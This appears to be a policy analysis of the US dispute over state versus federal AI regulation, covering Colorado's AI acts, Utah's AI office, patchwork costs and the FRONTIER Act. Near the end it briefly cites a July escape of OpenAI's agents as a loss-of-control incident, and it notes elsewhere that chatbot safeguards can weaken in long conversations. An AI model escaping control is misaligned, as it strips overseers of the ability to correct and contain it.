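Fifty legislatures also have more chances than one to notice a danger, and a mistake by Congress would apply to every state, leaving none for comparison. Whether state regulation is safer therefore depends largely on how often one state's mistakes affect the others. A rule that landlords must tell applicants about screening software will mostly affect the state that passes it, but a rule about how a company trains its model will also affect people elsewhere.

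The shortage of staff is harder to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, asks for federal help because bringing AI into government takes "time, funding and expertise". The paper is mainly about states' own use of AI, but a state that struggles to find people who can run these systems will also struggle to find people who can regulate them. NASCIO opposes blanket bans on state AI laws, so it has no wish to help supporters of preemption, but it is asking for money and so has some reason to emphasise what its members lack.

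### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado offers the best test of these worries, because it passed a broad AI law early and then had to live with the consequences.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Companies that built or used these systems had to guard against algorithmic discrimination and report any they found to the attorney general. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* describes Polis's unease about the act. He objected that discrimination law usually targets intent, while this act targeted results, and he would have preferred federal rules. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of a Denver AI company, worried about being held liable if a bank fed loan applications into a general-purpose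 tool.

State officials had trouble working out what the act covered. The legislature's nonpartisan analysts had at first budgeted nothing for state agencies, because most of the state's important software followed rules that people had programmed, and the act did not clearly apply to it. Then software companies added generative AI to office products. By September 2025, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), agencies disagreed about which systems fell under the act. The courts concluded that it applied to their probation software, which gives each person on probation a risk score. The courts asked for seven staff to deal with this and received half of one position.

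The act never took effect on any of its dates:

- Lawmakers first set 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025 they moved it to 30 June 2026, which left employers in "compliance limbo", as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025) put it.
- In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up delivered a new draft framework, but by late April no one had introduced a bill based on it, StateScoop reported.
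- In April the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause in their lawsuit. A magistrate judge then ruled out penalties until after a decision on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).
- On 1 May senators introduced a replacement. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records.

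The law firm Davis Polk explains that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes. Developers must instead document for their business customers what a system is for and where it is known to fail. Besides getting the notices and explanations, someone who is refused a job or a flat can ask for a human to review the decision and can have incorrect personal data corrected. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

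Weiser's office still had to write the detailed rules. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) allows $46,190 and 0.4 of an assistant attorney general's post for this work, in a single year. The analysts expect the process to be "extensive". They also note that the April court order covers any law amending the 2024 act and bars enforcement until Weiser has finished the rules and the court has issued its decision.

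At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and that the final rules would come out only shortly before the deadline (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Crenshaw also thanked the office for revisions it had made after an earlier round of comments. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two and a half years after Polis signed the first act.

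Critics of state regulation can draw heavily on Colorado's experience. Lawmakers passed the act before the state knew which of its own computers the act covered. Companies spent two years preparing for duties that were then dropped. The state assigned less than half of one lawyer's time to rules that apply to employers, banks, insurers and hospitals.

Defenders can answer that the delay worked. Lawmakers allowed nearly two years before the act took effect, heard the objections, and then voted by large majorities to fix much of what people had objected to. No company paid a penalty under the 2024 act. James Coleman, a sponsor of the replacement, said in a statement from the Colorado Senate Democrats that it "reflects years of work". As a sponsor, he has an interest in praising the new act, but its content supports his description.

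It is less clear that ignorance of AI caused the trouble. It was at least partly responsible for the confusion over which systems counted. But Polis's objection about intent and results was a disagreement about discrimination law, and an expert on neural networks could have taken either side. The libertarian Reason Foundation notes that Polis later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. That brings him closer than most governors to the headline's conclusion, but in his 2024 letter he had based his argument on the burden on companies of complying with different state laws, not on limited understanding.

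### Whether Congress understands AI better

Even if limited understanding disqualified governors from regulating AI, supporters of federal preemption would still have to show that Congress understands it better. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), a September Axios report, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they don't use AI or rarely have.

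Several powerful members of Congress say they don't use AI or need to learn more about it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no" when asked whether he used it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he ever had. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer on AI". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it. The one governor quoted at length, Andy Beshear of Kentucky, reads AI summaries in Google searches but otherwise doesn't use it.

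Some colleagues were appalled. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said he uses AI for everything, and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Pallone's office replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know that governments should regulate it.

Pallone's comparison works for deciding whether to regulate, but writing the rules takes more knowledge. A legislator who has never used a chatbot may not realise how easily its safeguards can weaken during a long conversation. But using AI every day doesn't teach anyone how a company tests a model before release. Tim Kaine, who says he has read a lot about AI but doesn't deliberately use it, may know more that is useful for legislation than a colleague who uses it to draft emails.

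The Axios report also can't show which level of government knows more about AI. The reporters did not survey a random sample and spoke mostly to members of Congress, so their interviews can't be used to compare how common limited understanding is in Congress and among governors. The federal government has advantages in staff, including a centre in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. But those staff work for agencies, and their expertise helps only if Congress gives the agencies rules to enforce.

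In September, Congress seemed far from regulating AI. Johnson called on the AI companies to regulate themselves, while the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs. If governors had stood aside that autumn because they did not understand AI, no better-informed regulator would have taken over, and the companies, which do understand AI, would have been left to regulate themselves.

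### Expert staff, audits and incident reports

Elected officials have long regulated things they could not have built. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law that made companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. Few of the members who voted for it could have explained the chemistry, but they knew what had gone wrong, and they left the checking to the chemists and doctors of the Food and Drug Administration.

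A governor can rely on the same division of labour, but only if the experts exist and are independent enough to disagree with the industry. Aviation shows the danger of relying on the industry's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration employs many engineers, yet it left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. States are much more exposed to this danger than federal agencies, since most can't come close to matching AI companies' pay. Cerkovnik suggested in 2024 that an expert commission should enforce Colorado's act instead of the attorney general, but lawmakers didn't make that change.

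Officials can learn about AI's failures more easily through audits and incident reports. A legislature can require companies to report failures without knowing how often they happen, and officials can then use the reports to decide where to look. Under a 2025 law, California requires developers of frontier models to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. In 2026 it became the first state to certify independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

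Colorado's new law on chatbots works in a similar way. Operators must have procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and must report to the attorney general every year, with whatever figures the office needs to judge how well the safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the law doesn't specify those figures, so the office decided to write rules on that too. This is a sensible way to regulate something the legislature didn't fully understand, because lawmakers left the technical question open and gave the office the power to answer it.

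The governors' request for audits and incident reports answers the complaint about understanding only if states, or a federal agency that shares its findings with them, also pay for people who can check the results. A company might report, for instance, that its chatbot showed a crisis hotline in 98% of conversations about suicide. To interpret that figure, an official would need to know how the company had identified those conversations. If it counted only the obvious ones, a chatbot that misses subtle cases would still score very well.

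### What a rule on use requires

Much of what governors want to regulate is the use of AI, which calls for a different kind of knowledge. Cox made this point at a Politico event in Washington in February 2026, when he objected to companies "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI*. A parent, a teacher or a child psychologist could tell him more about that harm than most machine learning researchers could.

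Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nudes rests on the same kind of knowledge. In September a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend the ban, finding that the balance between the company's interests and the public's "weighs heavily in favor of the state", which wants to protect people from the spread of sexualised images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He could reach that view without an explanation of how an image model works, and xAI's free speech complaint is a question for constitutional lawyers.

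When Colorado replaced its AI act, it shifted the focus from the technology to its effects on people, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes. The new act still raises technical questions, because it covers software that "materially influences" a decision. Suppose a hiring manager glances at an AI ranking of 200 applicants and then carefully reads only the top 20 applications. The manager makes the decision, but the other 180 people were excluded because of the ranking. The attorney general's office asked for comments on a stricter and a looser version of the test. California's rules on the same subject, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only where a business uses the output without real human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a reviewer must be able to interpret the output, look at other relevant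 information and have the authority to change the decision.

An official needs to know how people in a busy office behave when software gives them a ranking to choose well between these tests. Officials can learn this by watching and asking, without knowing how the ranking model was trained. They can still get it badly wrong, and they do need that technical knowledge to write a rule that only a model's developer can comply with.

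### States as laboratories

Supporters of state regulation often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented in 1932 when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. He wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". His argument assumes that lawmakers don't know in advance which policy will work, which makes limited understanding a reason to let several states try different rules before Congress picks one for everybody.

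From January, Colorado and California should be a fairly good experiment. California's rules mostly don't cover small businesses, while Colorado's apply to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. California generally requires businesses to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human, while Colorado relies more on explanations after a bad outcome. In two or three years, someone could check whether small employers in Colorado stopped using screening software, and how often human reviewers in each state overturned decisions.

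The argument can fail on Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk. If a developer follows California's rule in all fifty states, no state is left for comparison, and a bad rule affects the whole country. Experiments are also a poor way to learn about disasters. A state might discover that its safety rules were too weak only after a model had helped someone attack a water system, and other states might share the harm. A law also has to take effect before anyone can learn from its results. Colorado's 2024 act required a great deal of effort from businesses and officials but produced no data on its effects.

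Legislatures also rarely measure results. They may copy a bill from another state because it passed there, long before anyone knows whether it works.

### Utah's AI office

Utah, Cox's state, has gone furthest in trying to avoid these problems. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce and a programme called a learning laboratory. The office picks a subject, consults companies and researchers, and recommends legislation. It can also sign a temporary agreement that relaxes certain rules or penalties for a company that wants to try something existing rules make difficult. In return, the company accepts conditions and shares what it learns.

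The office began with mental health, signing its first agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a chatbot to support teenagers' well-being. In 2025 the legislature drew on the office's work to pass a law on mental health chatbots. The law requires these chatbots to tell users that they are not human. It also bars companies from selling what users confide in the chatbots and limits the use of those conversations for advertising. Whoever drafted these rules knew something about the product and had considered what a lonely teenager might type into it and who would want to buy that information.

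Illinois banned AI therapy altogether in the same year to address the same problem. Utah's approach allows chatbots that help people who can't get an appointment with a therapist, but it also allows ones that handle a crisis badly. It isn't obvious which state chose better, and a well-informed person could accept either state's reasons.

In January 2026 the office went further and let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. This is close to what Brandeis had in mind, a small trial in one state that limits the damage. Given Utah's office, it is hard to argue that state governments can't understand AI well enough to regulate any of it. But it is only one office, its projects deal almost entirely with the use of AI, and permission to run a trial doesn't show that patients do better. It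 is also weak evidence about a state that has no such office and writes its AI law in the last two weeks of a legislative session.

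## How supporters of federal preemption responded

Supporters of preemption often spoke about AI regulation in the weeks around 22 November, but they mostly addressed people other than the governors. No direct reply to the governors from David Sacks, Jay Obernolte or Ted Cruz had come to light by early December. That doesn't mean they dismissed the principles, since a congressional office can reply in a private letter or a local interview that no national outlet reports. Thanksgiving also fell in the first week.

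### Statements that coincided with the principles

Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He spoke three days before the governors published, so he was not replying to them. Taken literally, his opposition would apply to a federal law requiring developers to undergo audits as much as to a state one.

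Sacks was arguing with the AI industry. In September he said developers were responsible for safety and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to its own advantage. The governors also want independent reviews, so he may well object to their proposal too. But his charge was about Amodei's motives, and it would be harder to make against governors, who don't sell AI models.

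On the day the governors' principles came out, Obernolte said that Congress "actually could get this done this year". Charles adds that major parts of the package had already passed the relevant committees and were waiting for the House floor. Charles reports this alongside the principles, but not as a response to them.

Obernolte had argued for national rules in July, when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him promising "clear rules of the road" for developers and protection from catastrophic risk. In their summary, the sponsors justify uniform standards partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Obernolte wants independent evaluation and incident reporting, which are also the governors' two most specific requests. He and the governors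 disagree mainly about whether states may impose further requirements.

His Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, had already moved towards the governors' position on that question. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That was three days before the principles came out, so she wasn't responding to them either.

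Among Republican leaders in Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson had earlier called for self-regulation, and Cruz had proposed the 2025 moratorium. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Their draft would override state AI laws, but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

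### The companies and their trade groups

Matt Schruers gave the fullest statement of the industry's case after 22 November. He runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. On 1 December, he spoke on a panel in Washington with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Alan Butler, the executive director of the privacy group EPIC. Schruers was answering Fiefia and Butler, who were both critics of preemption, rather than the governors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He wanted a "harmonized national approach" that companies could follow in all 50 states.

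This is milder than a demand for a moratorium, perhaps because the industry had been losing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Schruers as leading the industry side of a fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. The governors also want more consistency, but they want the states to achieve it themselves.

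OpenAI has pursued national rules through the states. In July its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called this "reverse federalism", in which enough states pass similar laws to create a national standard before Congress acts. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape AI laws in New York and Illinois. She expected less industry resistance to a federal law modelled on those state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

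Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that supports a federal law overriding state AI laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with Lehane's praise for the state route. A donation from the company's president is not company policy. The two positions are also less opposed than they appear, since a developer that wants one set of rules can get it from similar state laws or from Congress. But a governor could reasonably wonder how long a company will support state laws that it hopes Congress will replace.

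Think tanks had supplied much of the argument long before the principles appeared. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold back new AI regulation, including state regulation. This was an early version of the moratorium that the Senate rejected a year later.

### The cost of a patchwork

Supporters of preemption often begin by citing the number of state bills. The White House said in December 2025 that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, so most of the bills were not adopted. Some of the 100 only set up a study group or told state agencies how to use AI, and those require nothing of software companies.

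ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. CCIA published its own survey of state legislation on the day of the panel. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the survey as evidence of bipartisan interest in AI regulation, which makes it harder to blame the patchwork of state laws on Democratic states.

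The cost of a patchwork of state laws is much harder to estimate. In a widely quoted 2022 estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, calculated that privacy laws in all fifty states could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. It extrapolated from the estimated costs of existing privacy laws. But only about twenty states had passed a comprehensive privacy law by the end of 2025, and an AI law may require quite different work.

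Preemption also wouldn't save the whole cost of state laws, because companies would still have to comply with the federal one. If a developer spends $3 million a year complying with three state laws, and complying with a federal replacement would cost $2 million a year, preemption would save it $1 million a year. If the federal law required more testing than any state law does, the developer could pay more than it does now. An estimate that leaves out the federal law therefore can't show how much preemption would save.

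Schruers argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. This is plausible, but state laws on frontier models largely avoid the problem. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires published safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is far below both thresholds. The argument is stronger against laws on the use of AI, such as Colorado's, which applies to organisations of every size.

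Schruers also gave an example of rules that can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they can use to do so. A chatbot company might have to check that a user is an adult without keeping a copy of the user's driving licence. It could hire a verification service that confirms the user's age and then deletes the document. That would satisfy both laws if the second restricts only what a company keeps, but might not if it also restricts what a company may collect.

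Butler answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could settle direct contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. The governors similarly ask both levels of government to avoid duplicate and conflicting rules. Neither proposal guarantees uniformity, because a state could add a new requirement the following year.

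### A hiring tool in Chicago, New York and Los Angeles

A hiring tool is a good test of the patchwork argument because several places already regulate such tools. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants out of 100, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview in Chicago, New York City and Los Angeles.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Employers there may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and they must give notice that they use AI. New York City has enforced its own law since 2023. California's rules on discrimination took effect in October 2025. The requirements for automated decisions in its privacy rules begin in January 2027 and mostly cover larger businesses.

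| Duty | Illinois | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice of the tool | Yes | Yes, at least ten business days before use | Yes, before use, from 2027 |
| Commission an independent bias audit | No | Yes, within the year before use, with a published summary | No, but testing for bias can help in a lawsuit |
| Offer a way out of the automated decision | No | Must explain how to ask for an alternative, but need not provide one | Generally an opt-out or a human appeal, from 2027 |
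| Keep the tool's records | No special period for scoring tools | No special period | Four years |

The employer can meet most of these duties together, because no law forbids what another requires. It can send everyone a single notice, ten business days ahead, with everything each place requires. It can also keep all its records for four years, offer every applicant a human appeal and leave postcodes out of the scoring. This costs more than complying with any one of the laws.

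The same audit can be used in all three places. Suppose the tool recommends 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants for interview, which gives selection rates of 40% and 30%. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher and gets an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. New York City makes the employer publish that ratio but sets no minimum. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 was a sign of possible discrimination, so a rejected applicant in Chicago or Los Angeles could use the published figure to support a claim. The employer would have good reason to dislike this, but it could still obey all three laws.

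The definitions cause more trouble, as Schruers warned. If a manager reads each score along with the application and an interview report, Illinois would probably still count this as using AI in hiring. New York City's law applies if the score replaces the manager's judgement or outweighs the other criteria. California's privacy rules don't apply if the manager's review counts as real human involvement. The employer must either get legal advice on each test or treat the tool as covered everywhere and do some unnecessary work.

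Employers can follow both Illinois's older law on recorded video interviews and California's rule on hiring data when each job is clearly based in one state. In Illinois, if AI analyses the video, the applicant can ask the employer to delete it, and the employer has 30 days to do so. California requires data from automated hiring systems to be kept for four years. The Illinois law covers jobs based in Illinois, so an employer can delete the Chicago videos and keep the Los Angeles ones. It is harder to tell which law applies to a remote job that someone could do from either state, and there a company could fairly ask for one rule.

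The employer also can't fix the ratio of 0.75 by adding points to women's scores. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by sex or race. The employer has to find out why the tool scores women lower and change that, for instance by removing a question that penalises career breaks. Preempting the state laws wouldn't solve this, because federal law also restricts hiring tests that screen out women without good reason.

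For this vendor, the patchwork of state laws means extra lawyers and paperwork but very few direct contradictions. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, might not help much. Kern said it would still let states regulate harms involving employment and discrimination.

### Interstate commerce and the biggest states

Sacks's claim about interstate commerce is the legal version of the patchwork argument. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden their trade too heavily.

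The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from elsewhere, so farmers in Iowa and other states would have to rebuild their barns or lose the California market. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it had large effects outside California. A frontier developer is in a similar position when California makes it publish a safety framework. The developer might still win if it could show that a law favours local companies, or that the burden clearly exceeds any local benefit, though the justices disagreed about how courts should weigh burden against benefit.

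The administration has also tried to use existing consumer protection law against state AI laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The commission argued that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law", Broadband Breakfast reports. A judge can disagree with the interpretation of the law that an agency gives in a policy statement.

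Congress could still preempt state laws by statute, and supporters of preemption have a fair democratic argument that it should. If three large states agree on safety rules with the biggest AI companies, as in Lehane's idea of reverse federalism, the other 47 get a national standard that their representatives never debated.

The governors partly concede this by asking Washington to lead on national and international risks. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. But he doesn't want the states to wait. His own Utah bill would have regulated AI developers, requiring them to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable, and he withdrew it earlier this year. Keith reports that he plans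 to bring it back in the coming session.

The White House's opposition to a Republican bill in Utah is better evidence of its view of state safety rules than Trump's general remark on 19 November is. That opposition also makes it hard to see the dispute as one between a Republican administration and Democratic states.

### Competition with China

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws will slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Obernolte frames this as keeping the United States "the global leader in AI". The argument holds only if state laws slow development or adoption noticeably and a single federal law would slow them less.

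The first step is doubtful for the laws on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. If compliance cost a developer $5 million a year, a purely illustrative figure, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a safety plan in California, and far less for OpenAI or Google. The real cost would have to be many times higher to matter in a race that depends largely on chips and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic also probably wouldn't have helped with the New York and Illinois laws if they thought these would put China ahead, though they may have been trying to prevent something worse.

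The argument is stronger for rules on how AI is used. If hospitals and banks put off buying AI tools because they can't tell which state rules apply, the country loses some of the benefit of having the best models. These delays are hard to measure because hospitals rarely announce that they have decided against buying a tool.

The governors answer that public distrust will slow AI down too, but their argument has the same weakness as the one they oppose. They haven't shown how much faster people adopt AI when a state regulates it.

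### Audits and public opinion

The panel on 1 December also discussed the independent audits the governors want. Schruers didn't reject them. He said lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The condition is reasonable because two auditors with no common standard could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But it could also be used to postpone audits for years, since international standards take a long time to write.

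Fiefia raised the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. An auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose the contract, so Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent these conflicts of interest without expanding government. Butler doubted that existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI, which complicates the case for federal preemption.

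Fiefia said that public support for mandatory audits appears strong. Someone who wants audits may not care whether a state or a federal agency orders them, so this support doesn't show which level of government people trust. Poll results on that question depend heavily on wording. A majority would probably side with the states if asked whether Congress should stop them from protecting children from chatbots, and with Congress if asked whether companies should follow one clear national standard or fifty different ones. Many people could give both answers and be consistent if they wanted a federal floor.

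### The legislation in early December

Obernolte said in late November that a bill could pass in 2026, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December. Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

House leaders had been less hopeful than Obernolte. On 16 September Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to say when the committee would vote on a bipartisan AI bill, and said it might not happen until next year. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I'm not saying nothing will happen." Obernolte may have been referring to other pieces of the package when he said major parts had passed through committee, so the two men's statements may not conflict. NPR reported the same week that Congress was more willing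 to regulate AI but had no obviously quick path to doing so.

The midterm elections then gave Democrats a reason to wait. They will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Cruz and Guthrie will lose their committee chairs and much of their power to decide which bills get a vote. Kern said that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting concessions they had negotiated in the current Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can't pass preemption in December without some Democratic votes.

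They may be waiting for something like Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text had not been published as of late November. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, wants to go much further and require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports.

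The Democrats will also face difficulties. Trump can veto a bill that leaves strict state laws in place, and they would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. In the Senate they will also need Republican votes to reach 60. Fiefia objected even to the temporary ban on new state rules that Obernolte and Trahan had proposed, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Utah's next legislative session begins in January, so he may get a vote on his own bill before Congress votes on theirs.

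## Where the governors and the preemption bills would draw the line

The governors and the sponsors of the main House bills would divide AI regulation in nearly the same way. Both would give the federal government the lead in regulating how AI is developed and leave regulation of its use to the states. In March the White House also put development on the federal side.

The dispute is over what a state may still do on the federal side of that line. A state can let the federal government lead on a risk and still make its own rules about it, and the governors never offered to stop making them. In February, Nextgov, a news site, reported that Cox supported state rules on some aspects of both development and deployment. The White House would forbid all state rules on development, and the House sponsors many of them.

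### Which state laws Congress would displace

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short list of recommendations that do not bind Congress (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which it does not define.

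Two further limits concern the use of AI, which the governors want states to regulate. States should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and they should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If a fraudster used a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank, a state could prosecute the fraudster but not fine the chatbot's developer. States would keep their zoning powers over data centres, their rules on their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

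The National Governors Association summarised these recommendations in March without objecting to them. Its *In Summary* describes a preference for a larger federal role in "setting baseline AI policy". The White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. That would limit what states could require, although "baseline" sounds like a minimum they could exceed.

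Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, on 4 June with two more sponsors from each party. For three years, Section 121 would displace state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. General laws, laws on use or deployment, and common law remedies such as negligence lawsuits would survive. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the displaced laws would extend well beyond safety. A document from Trahan's office listed among them California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose what data they trained on, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content.

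The same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the broad word "development" with three subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive this version, since it isn't about catastrophes. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so its preemption would be permanent unless Congress repealed it.

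| | November principles | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | None directly | Laws on development and laws that impose "undue burdens" | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Developers' duties on the three subjects |
| Duration | Not applicable | No end date | Three years | No end date |
| What states keep | Rules on use, within their own responsibilities | General laws, zoning, their own use of AI | General laws, common law remedies, rules on use and deployment | General laws, rules on use and deployment, protection of minors, their own use of AI |
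| Main federal duties | Independent reviews and incident reports | Age checks and safety features for minors | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders |
| Who has those duties | Developers of "advanced" models, undefined | AI services that minors are likely to use | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers |

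No public text of the package Charles describes had surfaced by early December, so its preemption clause could differ from both versions.

### What developers would have to do instead

The FRONTIER Act includes both of the governors' specific requests and gives far more detail on how they would work. Any company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's uses and risks when it releases it. The company would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably count, because the definition includes losing control of a model.

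Larger developers would have to do more. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the plan. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

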